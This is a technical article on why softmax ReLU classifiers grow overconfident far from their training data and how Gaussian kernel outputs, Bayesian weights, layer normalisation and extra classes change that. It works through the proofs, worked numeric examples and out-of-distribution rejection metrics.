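# Confidence far from the training data: softmax ReLU classifiers and radial basis outputs

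## Confidence, rejection and two kinds of output layer

An image classifier assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9 or the stages of an eye disease. An ordinary classifier returns a class even for a picture that belongs to none of them. It also returns a number, the confidence, which whoever runs the system can use to decide which answers to accept. In the most common design, this number is unreliable for pictures far from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that when a ReLU network (one built from linear maps and the function max(0, t)) has a softmax output, its confidence in some class approaches 1 as the input moves further from the training data in nearly every direction. An older design scores each class by a Gaussian kernel,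 a bell-shaped function of distance, so its scores shrink as the distance grows.

Confidence matters because people use it for rejection, which means declining to classify an input when the confidence falls below a threshold. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) trace the idea to papers that Chow and Hellman published in 1970, decades before deep learning. They divide such a system into a predictor, which picks the class, and a rejector, which determines whether the system outputs the prediction or passes the case to a human expert. *Enhancing Safety in Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2025) simulates the simplest kind of rejector, which sends a retinal scan to a specialist if the classifier's confidence is below a threshold such as 0.7. The study varied the threshold between 0.5 and 0.9 to measure the trade-off, since a higher threshold lets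 fewer mistakes through but leaves more scans for the specialist.

A rejector of this kind relies only on the predictor's score, so it can be no better than that score. The alternative is a separate filter that examines the picture before the classifier does. Hendrickx and colleagues note that such a filter works with any predictor, but it cannot take into account where that predictor tends to make mistakes, and engineers typically use it only to catch inputs unlike the training data.

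### Logits and the softmax

A neural classifier has two parts. The feature extractor, which is every layer but the last, turns the input into a vector of numbers called features. The output layer turns the features into one score per class. Nearly all of what follows is about the output layer, but the problems tend to come from the feature extractor.

A softmax output begins with a raw score for each class, the logit, which is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. It then raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

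p(class i) = exp(logit i) / (exp(logit 1) + … + exp(logit K))

The K softmax outputs are positive and sum to one, and the largest is the confidence. For three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying every logit by five gives 10, 5 and 0, which keeps the classes in the same order but raises the confidence from 0.67 to 0.993.

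Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of −50, −51 and −52 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0, so a picture that scores badly for every class can receive the same confidence as one that scores well for several. *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) describes this as a closed-world assumption, since the probabilities must sum to one over the known classes, leaving none for "something else". A softmax is least confident when it gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K.

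### The Gaussian kernel output

The other kind of output layer stores a point for each class, the centroid, and scores the class by how near the features lie to it:

K(class c) = exp(−distance² / 2σ²)

Here σ, the length scale, sets how fast the score falls as distance grows. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) introduced a version called DUQ, in which the features are multiplied by a separate matrix for each class and the squared distance is averaged over the coordinates of the result. Its image experiments used σ = 0.1, which makes the denominator 0.02. A mean squared distance of 0.01 then gives a kernel value of about 0.61, while 0.05 gives 0.08 and 0.1 gives 0.007.

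The confidence is again the largest score, but the scores no longer have to sum to one, so they can all be close to zero, which is impossible with a softmax. This happens when the features lie far from every centroid, and the output then amounts to "none of these".

Kernel outputs, also called radial basis outputs, date back at least to LeNet-5, the digit recogniser that LeCun and colleagues published in 1998. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra, 2018) points out that LeNet-5 compared its features with a stored vector for each class. (A radial basis function, or RBF, is a function of distance from a point.) Softmax outputs trained faster and were slightly more accurate, so they soon displaced this design. DUQ revived it with a steadier training method, and *Beyond a Single Signal* (2026) still uses the simple form, with one centroid per class and no class matrices,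 as a comparison method.

### Open and closed regions

The two layers differ most in the shape of the region that each accepts. Suppose a softmax output has two classes and a threshold of 0.9. Its confidence in class 1 exceeds 0.9 exactly when logit 1 exceeds logit 2 by more than ln 9, about 2.2. Both logits are linear in the features, so their difference is too, and the accepted features are all those on one side of a flat boundary. This region extends to infinity, even with a stricter threshold. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the required gap from 2.2 to 4.6, which shifts the boundary but still accepts everything on one side of it. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) observes that, within the accepted region of such classifiers, confidence rises with distance from the boundary, whether or not any training data lie there.

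With more classes, the boundaries stay flat. Before any threshold is applied, a finite number of regions covers an infinite space, so at least one region must be unbounded. A class wedged between others can in principle have a bounded region, but trained networks tend not to have such classes. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, measured the last-layer weights of several networks and found that the classes' weight vectors had similar lengths and roughly evenly spaced directions. When the lengths are equal and the directions differ, every class has an unbounded region, because moving along a class's weight vector raises its logit faster than any other class's.

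A thresholded kernel output accepts inputs inside a ball. With σ = 0.1, a kernel value above 0.5 requires a mean squared distance below 0.014, and a value above 0.9 requires one below 0.002. The output rejects everything outside the balls, at any distance, so the accepted regions are closed. Habib Zadeh and colleagues call this "rejection by lack of data", a phrase they take from Bottou and Vapnik.

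The threshold is what makes each class's region closed. Without one, a kernel output picks the class with the nearest centroid. If all classes measure distance in the same way, this rule divides the whole space along flat boundaries, much as linear scores do. The two layers may then agree on every label and differ only in confidence. A bell-shaped function also does not guarantee a closed region. *Open-Set Support Vector Machines* (2016) makes this point about support vector machines, an older family of classifiers that can sum Gaussian kernels centred on training examples, add a constant, and compare the result with zero. Far from the data the kernels vanish, so the result depends only on the constant. If the constant is positive, the machine accepts every input that is far enough from the data.

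How much harm an open region does depends on whether inputs land far out in it. *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?* (2019) plotted the features of a small image network and found that unknown inputs seldom did. They gathered around the origin, where the logits are small and softmax confidence is usually low. This is a serious point in favour of the softmax, at least for ordinary pictures. However, softmax confidence flags unfamiliar inputs in a smaller region of feature space than a score based on the density of training features, which is close in spirit to a kernel output. Pearce and colleagues worked out where an input's features must fall to be flagged by a detector that accepts 95% of the training data. For softmax confidence, the features must lie closer to a boundary between classes than 95% of the training data do. For the density score,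 they need only lie outside the clusters of training data.

### Overlap and unfamiliarity

There are two reasons to reject a picture. A handwritten digit may look halfway between a 1 and a 7, and more training would not help because the classes themselves overlap. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. Or the picture may show a shoe, which a network trained on digits has no basis for classifying. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned and can be reduced with the right training data. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, caution that the split is a modelling convention, because the same variation can count as either kind depending on the choice of model and features.

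Hendrickx and colleagues make a similar distinction between ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection, but their notion of ambiguity also covers cases where the model is too simple for its task, such as a straight boundary fitted to classes that a curve separates.

A softmax threshold is suited to rejecting ambiguous inputs, because the logits of two competing classes are nearly equal and the confidence drops. Nothing in the formula forces a drop for unfamiliar inputs, so *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) describes the threshold as a way to reject uncertain predictions rather than unknown classes. A kernel output can respond to both conditions. Features far from every centroid give values near zero, and features between two neighbouring centroids give two middling values. But the confidence is only the largest value, so a single threshold doesn't distinguish the two cases, and van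 Amersfoort and colleagues say that they have no formal way to tell them apart. The difference could matter in a hospital, where an ambiguous scan needs a second opinion, while an unfamiliar one may mean a faulty camera or a disease that is not among the classifier's classes.

### Measuring rejection of unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one from a source unlike the training data. Researchers usually test OOD detection by training a network on one collection of pictures and then mixing in pictures from another. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, set up this kind of test and proposed the largest softmax probability as a baseline score. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) also credits them with the term "out-of-distribution detection".

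The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen OOD input. Suppose three familiar pictures get confidences of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60, and two OOD pictures get 0.80 and 0.30. Of the six possible pairs of one familiar and one OOD picture, the familiar picture has the higher confidence in all but one (0.60 against 0.80), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

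Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, it can be high even when their values are badly wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits. The average confidence on the noise was 91%, but the AUROC was still 0.90 because real digits usually scored higher. Someone who took the 91% at face value would have accepted the noise, but a threshold based on the scores of real digits could have rejected much of it.

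A second measure, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, is closer to how people use a threshold. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) uses it, among others. It is the share of OOD inputs that pass the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, so lower is better. It can make a network look much worse than the AUROC does. Hein and colleagues trained an ordinary softmax network on photographs of house numbers and tested it on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The AUROC was high, at 0.938, but the threshold that accepted 95% of the house numbers also accepted 35% of the animals and vehicles.

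Both measures require a sample of OOD inputs, which may not be available before the classifier is used. Van Amersfoort and colleagues give the example of an MRI scan that shows a new type of disease. Whoever sets the threshold must then use only familiar data and rely on the output layer to give low confidence to unanticipated inputs.

A kernel output gives low confidence to features far from every centroid. But a region that is bounded in feature space need not be bounded in input space, because the feature extractor can map an unfamiliar picture to the features of a familiar one, an effect known as feature collapse. Whether rejection works in practice therefore depends on the feature extractor as much as on the kernel.

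## Proofs about softmax outputs: why confidence tends to one, and what alters the limit

For a softmax output, the theorem of Hein and colleagues covers the feature extractor and the output layer together. In a ReLU network of any depth, each logit eventually changes linearly with distance as the input moves away in a fixed direction. The gap between two logits then widens, which pushes the softmax confidence towards one. The remedies that keep a softmax all alter this gap.

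### Linear regions

Each unit of a ReLU network applies max(0, t) to a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, so at any given input it is either on or off. As long as the on-off pattern stays the same, a unit that is on passes its sum along and a unit that is off contributes nothing. The network is then a chain of matrix multiplications and additions, which collapses into one affine function:

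f(x) = Vx + a

Here f(x) is the list of logits, V is a matrix with one row for each class, and a is a list of constants. For a network with two hidden layers and weight matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃, V = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁, where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices whose diagonal entries are 1 for units that are on and 0 for units that are off.

The inputs that share a pattern form a linear region. Each hidden unit adds one linear inequality, which keeps that unit's sum on one side of zero, so with N hidden units each region is an intersection of N half-spaces. The region is therefore convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points. N units have at most 2^N patterns, so the number of regions is finite.

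An example is a small network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units, max(0, x₁) and max(0, x₂). The logits of classes 1 and 2 are the outputs of the first and second hidden units, and the logit of class 3 is always 0. The linear regions are the four quadrants of the plane. The logits are (x₁, x₂, 0) in the upper right quadrant, (x₁, 0, 0) in the lower right, (0, x₂, 0) in the upper left and (0, 0, 0) in the lower left.

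### Why every ray ends in one region

Hein and colleagues move away from the training data by multiplying an input x by a growing factor α, which traces a ray from the origin. The data are bounded, so a large enough α takes any nonzero input far from all of them. They prove in Lemma 3.1 that the ray stays in a single region from some α onwards.

Each region is convex, so the ray passes through it in one unbroken stretch. Finitely many of these stretches cover the whole ray, so one of them must be infinitely long. From the start of that stretch onward, V and a do not change.

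### Why confidence tends to one

On that last region, the logit of class k is a straight line in α:

logit k = α·s(k) + a(k)

The slope s(k) is the product of x with row k of V. Let m be the class with the steepest slope. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(logit m) gives

p(class m) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−α·[s(m) − s(k)] + a(k) − a(m)))

where the sum runs over every class k other than m. Each difference s(m) − s(k) is positive, so each exponential shrinks to zero as α grows, and the probability of class m tends to one. This is Theorem 3.1. The constants a(k) affect how far out it happens but not whether it does.

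Suppose the three logits along some ray are 0.3α + 1, 0.1α + 2 and −0.2α. At α = 1 they are 1.3, 2.1 and −0.2, so the network picks the second class with a confidence of 0.65. At α = 5 the first two logits are equal and the confidence has fallen to 0.49. Beyond that point the first class leads, and its probability is 0.73 at α = 10, passes 0.99 near α = 28 and reaches 0.9999 at α = 50. Confidence can therefore fall before it rises, and the theorem doesn't specify the distance at which the rise begins.

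The theorem assumes that V has no two identical rows in any region, and its conclusion holds for "almost any" direction. The tiny network shows what each condition excludes. In the lower left quadrant both units are off, every row of V is zero, and the confidence stays at 1/3 however far the input moves. In the upper right quadrant the rows all differ, but along the diagonal x₁ = x₂ the first two logits tie, and the confidence tends to 1/2. Such ties between different rows occur only on a finite number of lines (hyperplanes in higher dimensions), which together have no volume. The upper left quadrant also has two identical rows, for classes 1 and 3, but confidence still tends to one there because the logit of class 2 grows faster than both of theirs. The assumption is therefore stricter than necessary, since the result requires only that a single class have the steepest slope.

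Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network breaking the assumption, unless its output were constant anyway. Very small networks can come close to breaking it. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained 15 networks with a single input to imitate the function x². In one of them, every unit switched on in the same direction, so in the other direction all the units were off and the output became constant. With thousands of units and inputs, such a region extending to infinity is much harder to produce by accident, and Hein and colleagues note that nobody knows how to produce one on purpose during training.

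### Temperatures and thresholds

A common way to soften overconfident predictions is to divide every logit by a fixed number, the temperature. This divides all the slopes by the same number, so the steepest stays the steepest and the limit is still one. With a temperature of 10, confidence in the example above reaches 0.9999 at α = 455 instead of 50, but at α = 1 it falls from 0.65 to 0.37, barely better than a guess among three classes. A stricter rejection threshold also fails, because confidence exceeds any threshold below one when α is large enough.

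Hein and colleagues conclude that techniques which operate on the classifier's output cannot identify such inputs. This goes further than their theorem. The softmax probability saturates far from the training data and becomes uninformative, but the gap between the logits keeps growing, so a rejector could turn away any input whose gap is far larger than those of the training data. The theorem rules out only a rejector based on the assumption that higher confidence is always safer, which is how people ordinarily use a threshold.

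### Which networks the theorem covers

The argument requires only that the network be affine on each of finitely many convex regions. Fully connected and convolutional layers, residual and skip connections, and average pooling are affine. Max pooling and the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small factor instead of setting them to zero, are piecewise affine. Batch normalisation rescales each feature using a mean and variance. These are fixed at test time, so the layer is then affine too, and the theorem still applies.

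Many recent networks use the GELU, a smooth function that resembles the ReLU, and so have no linear regions. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) left open whether results of this kind extend to the GELU. The result that confidence tends to one does extend, because the GELU and the ReLU never differ by more than about 0.17. If one replaces the other throughout a network with the same weights, the difference stays bounded through every layer, so the logits change by at most a fixed amount, however large the input is. A gap between logits that grows without limit in the ReLU network must therefore also do so in the GELU network. Consistent with this, Rocha and colleagues trained a GELU network with 64 hidden units on x² between −3 and 3 and found that its output far outside this range was close to a straight line on both sides, with slopes of 5.50 and −5.93.

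Pixel values have an upper limit, so no valid image can be arbitrarily far from the training data, but inputs such as time have no such limit. Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, study a network that predicts the stage of the disease from a brain scan and a date. If a patient's records cover 2005 to 2008 and a new scan comes from 2025, the date is far from the earlier data even if the scan looks ordinary. Hoffmann and Klein prove that scaling only some of the inputs is enough to drive confidence to one. The fixed inputs add a constant to each first-layer unit's sum. Adding this constant to the unit's bias leaves an ordinary ReLU network in the scaled inputs alone.

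The proof requires the rows of V to differ in the entries for the scaled inputs, an assumption that Hoffmann and Klein do not state. If a network's outputs did not depend on the date, for example, its confidence would be the same in any year. Ulmer and Cinà, who scale a single input, include this assumption in their version.

### Layer normalisation caps confidence

Layer normalisation resembles batch normalisation but has a different effect. For each input separately, it subtracts the mean of that input's features and divides by their standard deviation. If every feature becomes a thousand times larger, the division cancels the factor. With n features, the normalised vector has a length of at most √n before the learned rescaling and shift.

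Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) prove in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that confidence can tend to one only if the gap between the top logit and each of the others grows without limit. They conclude that layer normalisation keeps confidence below some cap, because everything after it, including the logits, stays bounded. This holds as long as no skip connection carries unnormalised features around the layer.

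The cap can be so close to one that it has no practical value. With two classes and 512 normalised features, the feature vector has a length of at most 22.6. If the two classes' weight vectors differ by a vector of length 1, the gap between the logits can reach 22.6, so the confidence can come within two ten-billionths of one. If the difference has a length of 0.2, the cap is 0.989. The confidence also need not fall as the input moves away from the training data. Along a ray, the features before normalisation approach a fixed direction, so the normalised features approach a fixed point, and the confidence approaches the value that the output layer gives there.

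Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove a stronger result for networks that predict a number instead of a class. The result applies to infinitely wide networks trained to convergence by gradient descent on squared error. The average prediction of such a network, over random starting weights, is a weighted sum of values of the neural tangent kernel, one for each training example. This kernel depends only on the architecture. In a fully connected ReLU network without layer normalisation, the kernel grows without limit as the input moves away from the training data, and for some training sets the average prediction does too. One layer normalisation anywhere in the network bounds the kernel, and therefore bounds the average prediction across all inputs for any training set. In experiments with finite networks of 128 units per layer,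 predictions continued in a straight line beyond the data without layer normalisation and levelled off with it.

Ziomek and colleagues' bound depends on the training process as well as the architecture. They also show that, even with layer normalisation, some weights that minimise the training loss give arbitrarily large outputs. When a classifier can separate its training classes perfectly, cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, keeps falling as the logits grow, so training has no finite weights to converge to. Longer training can then keep raising the bound.

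Trained classifiers often behave better on real data than Theorem 3.1 might suggest. Rocha and colleagues discuss experiments by Kang and colleagues on eight datasets, in which the predictions of convolutional networks and Transformers drifted towards a constant as inputs became less familiar. This constant was close to the prediction that minimises average training loss, which is a probability of 1/K for each class when K classes are equally common. Rocha and colleagues attribute the drift partly to normalisation layers and partly to features that leave the output with little more than its constant terms. The drift also fits the earlier observation that unknown pictures tend to lie near the origin of feature space. It is consistent with the theorem, which describes inputs multiplied by a large factor rather than unfamiliar pictures of ordinary brightness.

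### Gaussian uncertainty over the weights

Training normally produces a single value for each weight. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) replace this value with a Gaussian distribution around it to represent uncertainty about the weight, then average the predictions over that distribution. Their proofs cover classification with two classes, where the softmax reduces to the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) of a single logit z.

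If the last layer's weights have mean μ and covariance matrix C, an input with features φ has a logit with mean μᵀφ and variance φᵀCφ. The average of the logistic function over this spread has no exact formula, but it is close to the logistic function of

z = μᵀφ / √(1 + (π/8)·φᵀCφ)

The denominator acts as a temperature that rises with the uncertainty of the logit. Far from the training data, the features grow in proportion to α, and so do the mean and standard deviation of the logit. Their ratio approaches a constant, so the confidence has a limit below one.

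How far the limit falls below one depends on the ratio of the logit's standard deviation to its mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the limit is 0.83. If it is half the mean, the limit is 0.96. If it is a tenth of the mean, the limit is within about one part in ten million of one, so the remedy makes no practical difference.

The result also follows without the approximation. Every set of weights drawn from the Gaussian defines an ordinary network, whose confidence in some class tends to one far from the data. But the predicted class varies between draws, so the averaged confidence tends to the share of draws that predict the more common class. When the standard deviation equals the mean, this share is 84%, close to the 83% from the formula.

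Kristiadi and colleagues prove an upper bound on the limit when only the last layer has uncertain weights:

limit ≤ logistic(‖μ‖ / √((π/8)·λ))

Here ‖μ‖ is the length of μ, and λ, the smallest eigenvalue of C, is the variance of the weights in the direction where they are most certain. A similar bound holds when all the layers have uncertain weights. The last-layer version is more useful in practice because it needs far less computation.

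This bound is less informative than it looks because the inequality behind it holds at every input. A bound of 0.8 would also keep the confidence on training data below 0.8, so a useful classifier needs a bound close to one. Whether its confidence then drops far from the data depends on the shape of C, which has to give more variance to directions that the training data did not constrain.

One way to obtain such a covariance is a Laplace approximation, which computes it from the curvature of the training objective at the trained weights. Weights that could change without making the objective much worse get a large variance. The method requires no retraining, and it leaves every two-class decision unchanged because z always has the same sign as the original logit. The remaining setting is the variance that the weights are assumed to have before training. Raising it lowers confidence far from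 the data, but also on the data.

Hoffmann and Klein use a last-layer Laplace approximation in their model of Alzheimer's disease and report substantially better long-term predictions than without it. The evidence is limited, because the long-term tests contain only 92 scans from one later phase of the patient study and 11 from another. They also used a small fraction of the long-term data to choose the assumed variance.

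### Infinitely many features

A limit below one can still be too high. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) remedies this by making the standard deviation of the logit grow faster than its mean. A finite ReLU network cannot do this, because beyond the last bend each of its features grows in proportion to α, so the logit's variance grows only like α² and its standard deviation like α.

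Kristiadi and colleagues' extension adds infinitely many ReLU features with random weights, whose bends lie at regular intervals all the way out. For an input at distance x, each feature that bends at a position c between 0 and x contributes (x − c)² to the variance, and these contributions add up to a total proportional to x³. The standard deviation therefore grows like α^1.5 while the mean still grows like α, so z shrinks towards zero. The confidence tends to 1/2 for two classes, and Kristiadi and colleagues prove that with K classes it tends to 1/K along every ray. Their proof treats the network as linear in its weights and uses an approximation for the average of the softmax.

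In the case above where the standard deviation of the logit equals its mean, suppose that the mean is α. Without the extra features, the confidence stays near 0.83 from α = 10 onwards. With them, it falls from 0.68 at α = 10 to 0.57 at α = 100 and 0.52 at α = 1,000. This decrease is slow, but the strength of the extra features is adjustable.

The random weights have mean zero, so the extra features add uncertainty without shifting the mean logits. The method centres and scales the training data to lie near the origin, where the features add almost no uncertainty, so they can be added to a network that is already trained. But they also add little uncertainty for inputs that are only moderately far away, so Kristiadi and colleagues attach extra features to the network's hidden layers as well, where an unfamiliar picture may stand out more.

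In tests with handwritten digits multiplied by growing factors, a network with Gaussian last-layer weights kept an average confidence well above 0.1, the ideal for ten classes. The version with extra features reached the ideal at a fairly small factor. Results on OOD pictures of ordinary brightness were less uniform. For a network trained on digits, adding the features reduced the share of OOD pictures that passed a threshold accepting 95% of familiar ones from 24.8% to 3.9%. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the share only fell from 29.8% to 29.6%. Using noise images to set the strength of the extra features lowered it to 24.2%. Both networks have the same guarantee in the limit, so the guarantee cannot explain the difference between them.

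### An extra class that dominates far away

Another remedy is to add a "none of these" class. An ordinary extra class is not guaranteed to have the largest logit far from the training data, because its logit is also linear in α there and another class's logit may grow faster. Rashid and colleagues instead make the new logit a positively weighted sum of the squared features. Far from the data, the features grow in proportion to α, so this logit grows like α² and overtakes all the others.

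The paper proves that in any network with such an extra class, the probability of an original class cannot tend to one. It also proves that in ReLU networks, under a mild condition like the one in Theorem 3.1, the probability of the extra class tends to one along almost every ray. The network then rejects the input by choosing the extra class. Unlike the Bayesian remedies, this method needs no averaging over weights, and the proof uses no approximations.

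The guarantee again concerns only the limit. If we add an extra class with the logit 0.01α² − 3 to the earlier example, whose first logit was 0.3α + 1, the extra class has almost no effect at α = 10, and the first class still has a probability of 0.73. At α = 28 the network is still wrongly confident, with a probability of 0.98 for the first class. The two logits are equal at α = 40, and by α = 50 the extra class has a probability of 0.998. The crossing point depends on the weights of the extra class, which Rashid and colleagues train on a separate collection of OOD pictures. The network's behaviour at moderate distances therefore depends on how well those pictures represent the inputs it later receives.

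### Scores that settle at a constant

Ulmer and Cinà state in their abstract that a broad family of uncertainty methods cannot reliably identify OOD inputs, which seems to conflict with these remedies. They consider a finite set of ReLU classifiers, which may be several networks trained separately (an ensemble) or one network run several times with different units switched off at random. From the set's predictions they compute four scores: the largest average probability, the variance of the class probabilities between networks, the entropy of the average prediction, and the mutual information, which is the part of that entropy due to disagreement. They prove that each score approaches a fixed value as a single input coordinate grows without limit.

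Ulmer and Cinà prove that the scores become flat as α grows. Flatness alone does not guarantee a limit, since log α also flattens but grows without bound. However, each network eventually stays in a last region of its own, where its logits are straight-line functions of α, and the softmax of such functions always has a limit. They also assume that V has no zero entries on these last regions. In one of their two-dimensional examples, about 6% of the plotted points violated this assumption, all in the same region.

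If each network in the ensemble has a single steepest logit, its probability for that class tends to one far from the training data. The average probability of each class therefore tends to the fraction of networks that predict it. If four networks out of five predict one class and the fifth predicts another, the confidence tends to 0.8 and the entropy to 0.50 nats. If all five predict the same class, the confidence tends to one, and the entropy, variance and mutual information all tend to zero.

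Rejection can therefore work even when the score is constant. If nearly all familiar inputs have a confidence above 0.95, a limit of 0.8 is low enough. Rejection fails in directions where the networks agree. Ulmer and Cinà's theorem doesn't establish how common such directions are, and they leave open how the constants depend on the diversity of the networks. In their illustrations, an ensemble trained to encourage diversity had less pronounced regions of constant uncertainty than the other methods.

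On this reading, the theorem is compatible with the result on Gaussian weights, where the confidence also settles at a constant. The two results average over different numbers of networks. A Gaussian covers every possible set of weights, so some of them always favour another class and the limit stays below one. Programs often estimate the average from a limited number of draws. If each draw has an 84% chance of favouring a given class, all ten of ten draws will favour it about 18% of the time, and in those cases the confidence tends to one.

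The other two remedies fall outside Ulmer and Cinà's assumptions. The squared features of the extra class make its logit non-affine on the last region. The infinite-feature extension has no last region, because there are always more bends further out. A network with layer normalisation is not piecewise affine either, but its scores along a ray still converge to constants.

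## The proof for Gaussian kernel outputs, and which distance-based outputs it covers

Far from the training data, logits built from Gaussian kernels all shrink to zero, and a softmax then gives every class the same probability. Layer normalisation keeps the logits of a ReLU network bounded there, but does not make them equal. Hein and colleagues state the Gaussian kernel result as Theorem 3.2, alongside their result on ReLU networks. They say the qualitative result was already known, although they could not find a reference for it, and they add a formula for the distance at which it takes effect.

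### The theorem and its proof

The classifier centres a Gaussian kernel on each training input. The logit of class k is a weighted sum of these kernels:

f(k) = Σ w(k, l)·exp(−γ‖x − x(l)‖²)

Here x is the new input, x(l) is the l-th training input, and w(k, l) is the weight of the kernel centered on x(l) in the logit for class k. The constant γ sets how fast the kernels fall off with distance, and equals 1/(2σ²) for a length scale σ. The distances are between the inputs themselves, not between features learned from them. A softmax turns the K logits into probabilities.

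The theorem also uses r, the distance from x to the nearest training input, and α, which is unrelated to the scaling factor α of Theorem 3.1. For each pair of classes, add the absolute differences between their weights over all the training inputs; α is the largest of these sums. Since no kernel value exceeds 1, two logits can never differ by more than α.

Theorem 3.2 says that, for any ε above zero, if

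r² ≥ (1/γ)·log(α / log(1 + Kε))

then every class probability lies between 1/K − ε and 1/K + ε. The logarithms are natural.

The proof, in the *Supplement to “Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions”*, first bounds the gap between two logits, which is a sum of weight differences, each multiplied by a kernel value. Every training input is at least r away from the test input, so no kernel value exceeds exp(−γr²), and the gap is at most α·exp(−γr²). The condition on r implies that this bound is at most log(1 + Kε).

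Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(f(k)) then gives

p(class k) = 1 / Σ exp(f(i) − f(k))

where the sum runs over all K classes, including k. Each exponent lies between −log(1 + Kε) and log(1 + Kε), so each term lies between 1/(1 + Kε) and 1 + Kε. The probability is therefore at most (1 + Kε)/K, which is 1/K + ε. It is at least 1/(K(1 + Kε)), which is no smaller than 1/K − ε because 1/(1 + t) ≥ 1 − t for any positive t.

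Hein and colleagues state the theorem for networks trained with cross-entropy, but the proof holds for any weights and centres. It therefore also covers the classifier in *Class Probability Estimation via Differential Geometric Regularization* (2015), which has the same form but adjusts its weights by a geometric gradient flow.

The proof depends on the logits having no constant term. If they have one, only the constants affect the confidence far from the data, as in a support vector machine with Gaussian kernels. With constants of 2, 0 and 0 for three classes, the confidence tends to 0.79 instead of 1/3. The constants are easy to overlook because standard linear layers include them by default.

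### How far away the guarantee begins

With γ = 1, α = 10, ten classes and ε = 0.01, log(1 + Kε) is 0.095. Dividing α by this gives 105, whose logarithm is 4.65, so r must be at least √4.65, or about 2.2. Beyond that distance, every class has a probability between 0.09 and 0.11. Raising α to a million only raises the minimum r to 4.0.

The required distance grows this slowly because the kernel value falls like exp(−γr²). Making the weights 100,000 times larger adds only log(100,000), or 11.5, to the required value of γr², and taking the square root to get the distance shrinks the effect further. The slow growth matters because α is a sum over training inputs and can easily be large. With 50,000 training pictures, an average weight difference of 20 makes α a million. A useful classifier also can't have a very small α, because a confidence of 0.99 among ten classes requires a gap of at least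 6.8 between some pair of logits, so α must be at least 6.8.

A kernel with a heavier tail would lose this advantage. *Improving Sample Efficiency with Normalized RBF Kernels* (Pineda-Arango, Obando-Paniagua and colleagues, 2020) tests both the Gaussian kernel and an inverse-distance kernel, 1/(distance² + δ), where δ is a small constant. If inverse-distance kernels were the logits in Theorem 3.2, the same argument would require a distance of about 10 for α = 10 and more than 3,200 for α = 1,000,000.

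The required distance depends more on γ than on α. Dividing γ by four doubles the distance, and γ has to be small enough for kernel values to stay well above zero at new inputs of a familiar kind. Suppose the inputs are pictures of 28 by 28 pixels with values from 0 to 1, and that a new picture of a familiar kind typically lies 6 units from the nearest training picture. Setting γ to 1/36 gives a kernel value of 0.37 there. The guarantee then holds beyond a distance of 13 if α is 10, and beyond 24 if α is a million. Two such pictures are at most 28 apart, the distance between an all-black one and an all-white one, so with large weights the theorem may cover few valid pictures.

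An input can be rejected before its class probabilities are nearly equal. With ten classes and a rejection threshold of 0.5, ε = 0.4 is enough, and the two distances fall to 8 and 22. The formula also overestimates the distance needed, because it treats every training input as if it were as close as the nearest one.

### Three ways to turn distances into confidence

Theorem 3.2 covers kernels that supply the logits of a softmax. DUQ and similar classifiers instead use each class's kernel value directly as its score. This score tends to zero as the distance from the class centroid grows, and it falls below a threshold t once that distance exceeds √(log(1/t)/γ). The formula contains no weights, so it has no α term.

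A designer who wants the scores to sum to one might divide each kernel value by their total. This looks harmless, but it removes the protection. With one centroid c(k) per class and an input or feature vector z, the result is

p(class k) = exp(−γ‖z − c(k)‖²) / Σ exp(−γ‖z − c(i)‖²)

This is a softmax whose logits are negative squared distances. Expanding the square gives

−γ‖z − c(k)‖² = −γ‖z‖² + 2γ c(k)·z − γ‖c(k)‖²

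The term −γ‖z‖² is the same for every class, so it cancels from the numerator and denominator of the softmax. This leaves each class with a weighted sum of the coordinates of z plus a constant, which is an ordinary linear logit. The same derivation appears in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017), whose method classifies inputs by their distance to class averages, and in the work of Pineda-Arango and colleagues.

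The accepted regions are therefore unbounded. As z moves away in a fixed direction, the class whose centroid lies furthest along that direction has the logit with the largest slope, and its probability tends to one unless another class ties with it. The softmax cancels the term that made all the kernel values small and keeps only the information about which centroid is nearer.
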